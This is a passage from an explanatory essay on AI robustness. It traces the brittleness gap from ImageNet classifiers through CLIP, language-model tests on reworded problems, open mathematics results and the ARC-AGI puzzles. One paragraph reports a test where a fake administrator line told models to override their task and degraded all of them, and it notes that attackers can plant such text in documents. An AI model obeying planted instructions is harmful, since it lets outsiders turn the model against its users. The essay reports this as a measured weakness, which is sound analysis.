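Here $f$ is the model, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from a standard accuracy of $x$. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the line is $\beta(x) = 1.1x - 18$, in percent.

| Invented model | Standard test | New photographs | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
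|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 59 | +6 |

B scores 11 points higher than A on the new photographs, which is the lead expected from its higher standard score. C has the lowest accuracy on both tests but is the only robust model of the three, because its accuracy drops by 5 points on the new photographs, while that of an ordinary model with the same standard score would drop by 11.

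Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 models, 86 of which used some technique meant to improve robustness. Many of these techniques worked against artificial changes, such as blur and noise, but gave little or no benefit on new photographs. Across models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to deliberate attacks. Lohn's tests on blurred and darkened pictures are therefore a poor guide to how well classifiers perform on new photographs.

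Only more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help much. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a network also trained on 300 million Google images lost 7.5 points where the line predicted 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images gained nothing. Training on smaller random samples of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so robustness did not seem to depend on the number of images. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness on real data "will likely require new algorithmic ideas". Barbu and colleagues had come to a similar view about ObjectNet. They expected the benefits of more data to level off and thought that changes to network design might bring the next large improvement.

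The gap closed much faster on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among models better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. A test built from one model's mistakes partly measures that model's peculiarities, so low scores on it are weak evidence about how later models will perform.

### How CLIP closed much of the gap

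In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million internet pictures and their accompanying text. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training adjusts both so that a picture's numbers end up close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the caption whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. It can therefore sort pictures into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet's labels.

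The table compares CLIP with the Google-data network from the previous section, one of the most accurate of its time. Scores are percentages correct.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 88.3 | 80.2 | 68.5 | 47.6 |
| CLIP | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 60.2 |
| CLIP with a final layer fitted to ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 66.2 | 57.4 |

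CLIP was 12 points worse on ImageNet but better on ObjectNet and on sketches. About 2 points of its ObjectNet score came from using that collection's own names for the objects. Recht and colleagues' line predicts about 64% on ImageNetV2 for a model with CLIP's ImageNet score. CLIP scored roughly 6 points above that prediction, and this margin is its effective robustness. Across seven collections of new images, CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. The model with one skill number per classifier no longer fitted the results, because CLIP and an ordinary network, ResNet-101, tied on ImageNet but differed widely on other image collections.

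When Radford and colleagues fitted a final layer to ImageNet's training pictures (last row of the table), accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9 points, but average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly, and the gain in effective robustness almost disappeared. They could not confidently explain this result. They pointed out that earlier studies had looked almost entirely at models trained on ImageNet, and so could not show whether the lack of robustness came from deep learning or from ImageNet.

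The CLIP researchers were also sceptical about their own result. CLIP got only 88% right on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a very simple statistical method classifies with over 92% accuracy. The researchers searched the training data and found almost no pictures like these digits. They thought CLIP did little about brittleness itself and relied on what they called a naive assumption that, with a large enough training collection, "all data will be effectively in-distribution".

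### Better generalisation or more familiar pictures

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the pictures and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The CLIP-style model was no more robust than the other. They also trained a model without a language network on a varied set of internet pictures, and it performed about as well as CLIP trained on the same set. They concluded that the variety of the pictures accounted for almost all of the gain in robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because they let researchers use pictures that nobody had labelled.

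This finding may mean that varied pictures teach a network features that work on unfamiliar images, or that the training collection already contains the supposedly unfamiliar images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility and found that CLIP had not simply memorised near-copies of the test pictures. They took about 200 million training pictures, removed every one that resembled a test picture more closely than anything in ImageNet did, and trained CLIP again on the rest. This removed 8.3 million pictures for the sketch test. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50% to 45%, whereas they would have expected about 14% from an ImageNet classifier with the same score on the standard test. The corresponding removal for ObjectNet made almost no difference.

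Removing sketches that resemble the test sketches from CLIP's training data leaves many others. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images in a collection reduced this way. The researchers labelled 19,000 pictures by hand, used them to train a program that separates photographs from such artwork, and extracted 57 million photographs. CLIP trained only on these photographs averaged 18% on artwork, compared with 40% for CLIP trained on a random sample of the same size. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with artwork raised the score to 41%, with almost no loss on photographs, so CLIP's skill with artwork depended heavily on having seen artwork in training.

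On the photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as the one trained on everything. This could be generalisation to new positions and settings, but the researchers had sorted the pictures by style and not by pose, so the 57 million photographs may well include chairs lying on their sides.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found partial support for both explanations. They trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches of a fixed set of objects. Models trained almost entirely on photographs were 19.5% accurate. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy to 30.1%. Models whose training included sketches of the tested objects reached 44.3%, so variety alone achieved a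 little over two-fifths of that improvement. Variety did not help with every style, and the models still failed on very crude doodles.

In the same experiments, adding sketches of some objects to the varied mixture slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of others, to 28.1%. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to treat any sketch as one of the objects it had seen sketched. When they replaced the added sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Broader data can therefore remove one shortcut and introduce another, depending on what the additional pictures have in common.

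### Evidence from 2026

Researchers still use these collections. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, uses ImageNetV2, sketches and ImageNet-A to compare ways of adjusting CLIP to new images while it is in use. Protection against deliberate attack still does not carry over to naturally difficult images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that versions of CLIP hardened against attack did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests on such images.

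The remaining concerns mostly involve images less like everyday photographs. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that answer questions about pictures, accuracy may fall sharply on medical scans, charts, screenshots and unusual viewpoints. Small edits that should change a model's answer, such as altering a number in a chart, often do not. CLIP's scores do not establish how well the much larger models of late 2026 handle such cases.

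### What the gap meant for forecasts

In 2020 there were good reasons to expect the gap to last. It had appeared in every leading classifier since 2012, a line described it almost perfectly, and dozens of techniques had failed to change it. But the models that defined the line had all learned from the same million or so photographs in ImageNet, so people could easily mistake a pattern in those models for a property of deep learning in general.

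CLIP appeared less than a year after Taori and colleagues' paper. It used no new theory of robustness, and other groups had already trained smaller models on pictures and captions. Taori and colleagues had correctly identified varied data as the most promising remedy, but their results gave little indication of how much it could help. Radford and colleagues' doubts were also reasonable, since CLIP still failed on kinds of pictures that its training data didn't cover. There is now a similar dispute over whether the abilities of language models trained on mathematics and code reflect real transfer or just broad training data.

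This history weakens the brittleness argument's premise that the gap will not close within the forecast period. When a gap has stayed the same for years, that is good evidence that it will persist under the same kind of training, but much weaker evidence that it will persist once developers can collect a wider range of examples. They could do this for pictures because the internet already held hundreds of millions with captions. Forecasters therefore have to consider whether examples of a dangerous task exist or whether developers could produce them.

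## Language models on reworded and altered problems

CLIP owed most of its robustness to varied training pictures. Language models train on an even wider range of material, text scraped from across the web, which makes them hard to test. That text may include standard exam questions, so a correct answer can come from memory. Researchers therefore alter familiar problems and measure how far the score falls. Three studies from 2023 to 2025 supplied much of the evidence that language models imitate worked examples instead of reasoning. Critics have since found faults in two of them, and newer measurements suggest a narrower weakness.

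### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 kinds of task that language models handled well and changed the rules slightly. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as the usual base 10. In base 9 the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine, so 45 + 36 makes 82 instead of 81, although the method of adding and carrying is the same. Another task used a made-up programming language, identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In a third, the models had to judge whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped places.

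The researchers treated a task as a function $f_w$ that turns an input into an answer under a set of conditions $w$, such as the number base. They then compared accuracy under the usual conditions and the altered ones:

$$\text{acc}(f_{w_{\text{usual}}}) - \text{acc}(f_{w_{\text{altered}}})$$

If both versions are equally hard, a model that has learned the general method should score about the same on each. A large difference suggests that its method works only under the usual conditions. Since a model might also fail by misreading the new rule, each task came with a simple comprehension check. For base 9, the model had to give the next number after a given one, such as 20 after 18.

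GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did consistently and substantially worse on the altered tasks, but still beat chance on most of them. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also often relied on narrow procedures. Part of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder. Most adults would also add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9, so switching to it is a bigger change than making the paddle red in Breakout.

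### New names, new numbers and an irrelevant clause

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. The resulting 5,000 questions need the same reasoning steps as the originals and should be hardly any harder for a schoolchild.

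GSM-Symbolic also includes longer versions of some questions. One asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The longest version adds a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

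The researchers tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three small open models and two of OpenAI's best models of 2024.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
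| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They also doubted that more data would help. When they trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, it got slightly better at those and worse at questions with two. But their forecast should be treated with caution, because in their own results two extra clauses halved the small models' scores and barely affected o1-preview's. The difficulty with longer questions was already disappearing in the best models of the time.

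### How much of the drop was real

The drops from new names and numbers were mostly a few points, which is too small to measure well with 100 questions. A score of 85% on that many questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Generating 50 versions of each question doesn't fix this, because all 50 share the difficulty of the original.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows for this. For each model they estimated

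$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,v + u_q$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_q$ captures how hard question $q$ is in all its versions. If new versions hurt, $b$ is negative. It differed reliably from zero in only eight of the 20 models. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Allowing for this removed the effect in half of the eight. In five of the eight, the effect also stopped being significant under all four alternative formats that Długosz and colleagues tried for the worked examples in the prompt.

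This test could miss a real drop of two or three points, so the other 12 models may not be fully robust. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they consider extensive statistical testing irrelevant to the purpose of their paper.

Adding irrelevant clauses cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 95% to 63%, a drop too large to be explained by chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that many such clauses are ambiguous. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 was used to write new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then showed almost the same drop as in the original study. GPT-5.5 judged which clauses were truly irrelevant. It rejected, for instance, a remark that some bags had held 8 kilograms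 each last season, since a reader might take that as the weight to use. On the 117 questions that remained, the drop was between 0 and 2 points.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the effect, but a language model selected which clauses to keep, and it may have removed the ones that confuse language models. The two models that audited the clauses also differed on many of them, one keeping 12% and the other 36%, although the drop vanished under either selection. Ambiguity also doesn't explain some of the original mistakes well. Small kiwis should still be included in a count of kiwis, and o1-preview used last year's lower prices in a question that asked what Liam should pay now.

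### Puzzles that get longer

Mirzadeh also co-wrote the third study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

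Shojaee and colleagues compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without the written working, taking 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. The working did not help on small puzzles but did on medium ones, and accuracy on large ones fell to zero either way. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

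Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. A boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across, yet the models scored zero for failing to do it. (Lawsen credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing.) There was also a limit on length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek could produce up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A move takes about 10 tokens to write down, so a full solution needs roughly

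$$10\,(2^n - 1)$$

That is about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so these models could not have listed the moves for 13 disks, however good they were at solving the puzzle. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, which Lawsen also considers, a model could have listed the moves for 13 disks but not 14.

The length limit explains only part of the result. As Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed before 9 disks, a size that needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen's explanation is that the models ended their answers before reaching the limit, and one did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though there were few trials. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a fuller replication in which models still failed at around 8 disks when prompted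 one step at a time. The failures on River Crossing, however, did depend on the unsolvable cases.

Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a common student exercise, so a model could succeed at it by recall. The ability is still useful in practice, because a model that can run programs does not have to list 32,767 moves itself. The study is also weak evidence of brittleness, because adding disks makes the task longer rather than slightly different, and even a person would need patience to write out 255 moves without a mistake.

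### What still lowers scores in 2026

Newer studies apply many kinds of change to the same questions, so we can see which kinds still matter. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the wording of eight standard tests without changing their meaning. It added typos, stray characters or emotional phrases, or paraphrased the question. Judges found that 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed for the answer. The table shows the percentage points lost to the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests.

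| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Stray characters at the ends | Added personas or phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

On average across the four kinds of change, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points and GPT-5 lost 5.1. The GPT-5 figures probably understate its ability, because the researchers ran it in a mode that allows very little reasoning before the answer. Many testers use this mode to save computation. It is uncertain how much additional reasoning would have helped. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step in writing, its average loss from the worst word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

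Romanou and colleagues argue that these results are evidence against larger models outgrowing the problem. Their table supports this for typos and spacing, where Claude did only slightly better than much smaller models. The table does not support their argument for stray characters, which lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 20 points and the commercial models' scores by less than 2.

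They also measured how often a model's answer depends on the wording. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ its wording. The variation in $Y$ then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

A model that averages 50% might get the same half of the questions right in every wording, in which case all the variation in its results is between questions. A more brittle model with the same average might get every question right in half of its wordings, so that all the variation is between wordings. Wording accounted for about half the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The true shares may be lower, since each model answered each version only once and some answers may have changed by chance.

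Small changes to the answer choices can also change a model's answer. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, give an example from their tests of small open models. One model correctly identified a kind of interstellar gas, but after they reordered the options and replaced a wrong one with "All of the above", it chose "All of the above".

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, ran a more varied test of reasoning, expanding the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests of seven kinds, each at up to five levels of severity. The strongest of the four models tested, o4-mini, got 98% of the original problems right. It scored between 97% and 99% on versions with paraphrase, misspellings, odd formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding, in averages that gave the most weight to the most heavily altered versions. Gemini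 2.5 Flash was almost as steady. The older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68% when the problem contained irrelevant sentences, so at least one model still had the weakness that GSM-NoOp exposed.

Two kinds of change hurt all four models: adding an instruction that conflicted with the problem, and introducing an impossible premise. One such instruction was a line, supposedly from an administrator, telling the model to override the task. When the instructions were most forceful, even o4-mini fell below 80% of its normal accuracy. When the premise was impossible, three of the models pointed this out only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise calculated a number anyway. The smallest model, phi4-mini, pointed it out 47% of the time. By contrast, all four pointed out missing essential information more than 90% of the time.

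These failures depend partly on how the test defines success. Golsefid told the models to return a final number, which discourages objections to the question. There is also some reason for a model trained to follow instructions to follow a line that sounds official. Conflicting instructions are still a serious weakness, because someone can plant them in a document that a model will read. As with KataGo, average performance on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to performance against an opponent who has looked for the system's weak points.

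All the models in these studies are older or smaller than the best models of December 2026, which may well do better. The results show which problems had become rare by about 2025 and which had not.

### How imitation produces skill and odd failures

Bhatia's small model, trained on the 15-puzzle, shows how a system can solve hard problems and fail at easy ones. Bhatia encoded each solution as a sentence. The first 16 symbols give the starting board square by square, each later symbol names the tile that moves next, and a full stop marks the end. An ordinary puzzle-solving program, the teacher, produced a million of these sentences from random boards.

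Training made the teacher's next move more probable, given everything before it in the sentence. With $x$ for the starting board and $m_t$ for the teacher's move at step $t$, this means reducing

$$-\sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x) \sum_t \log p(m_t \mid x, m_1, \dots, m_{t-1})$$

On 2,996 of the 3,000 test boards, the network played exactly the moves that the teacher would have played. Memorising solutions would not have been enough for this, because the million training boards are only about 0.00001% of the more than ten trillion possible boards. The network learned a rule that also works on boards outside the training set.

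The same formula explains the failures. Training weights each board in proportion to $P_{\text{train}}(x)$, which is almost zero for boards close to the solution, so wrong answers on those boards had little effect on the training loss. The network also did not learn to be uncertain about them, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The position was familiar from training, since every solution passes through a board one move from the end, and the model makes that last move correctly at the end of nearly every game. But no training sentence began with such a board. Each began with a scrambled board and continued with a long series of moves, so the model probably produced the start of a long solution because that is what had always followed the first 16 symbols.

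The kiwi error may have a similar cause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many problems like it in which such a remark called for subtraction. A large language model has far more varied training than Bhatia's, and often reinforcement learning as well, so the example shows how such failures can arise but not how common they are.

### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, language models solved many problems that nobody had solved before, which suggests that they can do more than reproduce solutions they have seen. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem is to determine whether, under the equations of fluid flow, smooth motion can develop infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents took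 88 hours to prove that this can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer checked the proof.

Credit for the idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence that AI can find new methods, but still strong evidence that it can complete a very hard proof. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force.

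A count over many problems is more informative than one famous theorem, which could be a fluke. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. djbinder also tested whether AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, which might take more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

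### What is left of the recombination claim

Models' solutions to the open problems show that they do more than retrieve stored answers, since there were none to retrieve. This refutes one meaning of the claim that models only recombine their training data. Bhatia's toy model was earlier evidence against that meaning, because it correctly solved thousands of boards outside its training data.

The claim could also mean that models combine familiar steps in new ways. This may be true, but it sets no clear limit on what they can do, because every proof is a chain of steps, each valid by known rules, and many human theorems combine methods that other people had invented. To support a forecast, a critic would have to say which combinations are out of reach, and the problems solved in 2026 include some that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

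A more modest version has held up better. Models are more reliable on the kinds of input that were common in training, and their skill can depend on how someone presents a problem. The losses from typos, conflicting instructions and impossible premises fit this pattern, as do the 15-puzzle results. However, this is a claim about reliability and sets no upper limit on how hard a problem a model can solve.

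Failure on easy variants would limit a model's performance on hard problems only if solving the hard ones required solving the easy ones. That is usually true of people, who learn simple cases before difficult ones, but Bhatia's model learned the difficult boards without the simple ones. The inference from failure on a kiwi question to failure on a research problem assumed that models learn in the same order as people.

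The two kinds of test also treat errors differently. Lawsen gives a simple calculation for long answers. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.999, and one mistake spoils the answer, the chance of writing 10,000 tokens correctly is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

Suppose that a model makes 10,000 independent attempts at a proof, each with a 0.001 chance of success, and that a program can recognise a correct proof. The chance that every attempt fails is about 0.00005, so the model almost certainly succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, and agents that share their findings do more than try repeatedly. But the calculation shows why a system that is wrong nearly all the time can still solve a hard problem, whereas every mistake on a school test loses marks.

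The second calculation applies only to tasks whose answers can be verified. On other tasks, a user who gets one answer to a badly typed question still suffers the full effect of the model's mistakes.

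## The ARC-AGI puzzles, built to be unfamiliar

Even a reworded exam question may resemble one in a model's training data. The ARC-AGI puzzles avoid this problem by giving each question its own rule. (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence.) Untrained people could solve all three versions of the puzzles. AI systems did badly on each version at first, but by November 2026 the best systems scored above 95% on all three. Scores on the newest version depend heavily on the harness, however, so some of the brittleness that the puzzles measured came from how people ran the test.

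### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at any particular task. By that definition, a person who works out an unfamiliar game in ten minutes may be more intelligent than KataGo, which needed a vast number of practice games and learned only Go from them.

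A test of this kind of intelligence has to make memorised answers useless. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple made-up example, the first grids show blue outlines on a black background. In the second grids, the outlines without gaps are filled with yellow and the others are unchanged. Given a new grid, the solver should fill only the outlines without gaps.

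Each puzzle has a different rule, so knowing the answer to one does not help with the next. Three or four examples are too few for a system to learn the rule statistically. The Foundation also keeps the official test puzzles private. The puzzles use no words and assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that a closed shape has an inside. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one.

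### Scores on the grid puzzles

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020. The winner of a competition that year reached about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the next four years, but GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation.

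In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet argued that earlier language models stored millions of small procedures and retrieved whichever one fitted the prompt, but could not combine them into a new procedure for a new task. He thought o3 could, probably by searching through many possible chains of reasoning before it answered, though he was guessing about the mechanism because OpenAI had not published it. OpenAI had also trained the version that ARC Prize tested on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it was unclear how much of o3's performance came from practice with the format.

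ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complex, for instance by applying several in sequence. People need about five minutes per puzzle. Entries in the Foundation's yearly competition must run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry that year solved 24% of the private puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The winning team, from NVIDIA, generated artificial puzzles to train a small model, which continued training during the test.

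A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with a score of 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to the results the Foundation released on 4 December (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score and confirms that the test puzzles were hidden. The large commercial models had reached this level a few months earlier. ARC Prize's running table, *Results*, lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

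### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click a cell. Nothing on the screen explains what the keys do or how to win.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes several of the games. One, cd82, has a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to discover what the keys do, guess that the aim is to copy the pattern, and realise that this means turning the container the right way before dipping it. The games add complications in later levels. In ar25, for example, objects move as mirror images of each other, and from the second level the player can also move the mirror line.

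The score depends on how quickly the player learns. If an agent finishes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, it scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and the test stops any agent that takes five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total.

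The human baseline is demanding because it is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, which leaves out those who gave up. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept the games that at least two of them completed. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

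At launch, no leading model scored above about 0.5% on the private games. The best scores then rose quickly, as the table shows (in percent).

| Model, with month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
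| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3 | 100 |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table. The table doesn't name the harness, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one. The December competition also had an ARC-AGI-3 track, and Faisal gives its winning score as 72.56%.

### Why one model has two scores

A language model keeps no memory between moves. Before each move, the harness sends it a text description of the game so far, and the model cannot use anything the description leaves out.

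The standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, sends the model the earlier screens, moves and visible replies, but deletes the long private reasoning the model produced before each reply. Once the history passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages. A screen has 4,096 cells and each takes at least one character, so the model can see at most about 42 past screens. One level in the public games takes a person about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of that level before the model finishes it.

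With the provider's harness, the model keeps its private reasoning from move to move. When the history gets too long, the model's software summarizes it, a step called compaction, instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI tried these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, after noticing that the model seemed to study the game afresh on every turn. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex use the same settings.

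The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before each move. With the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, including none. With the standard harness, it scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, and each run cost more than the run at the same level with the provider's harness.

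Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

### Was the model brittle, or the test unfair?

In May 2026, before these results, ARC Prize had attributed the failures to the models. Its staff used AI tools to review 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and then checked the findings by hand. They described three common faults. A model might identify what a key did but not what it was for. Opus 4.7, for example, found both important keys in the game cd82 within six moves and still scored zero. A model might also mistake the game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and spend its moves applying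 the wrong rules. Or it might finish a level by luck and carry a false theory into the next. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions although it had misinterpreted what a click did, and it did not recover on the second.

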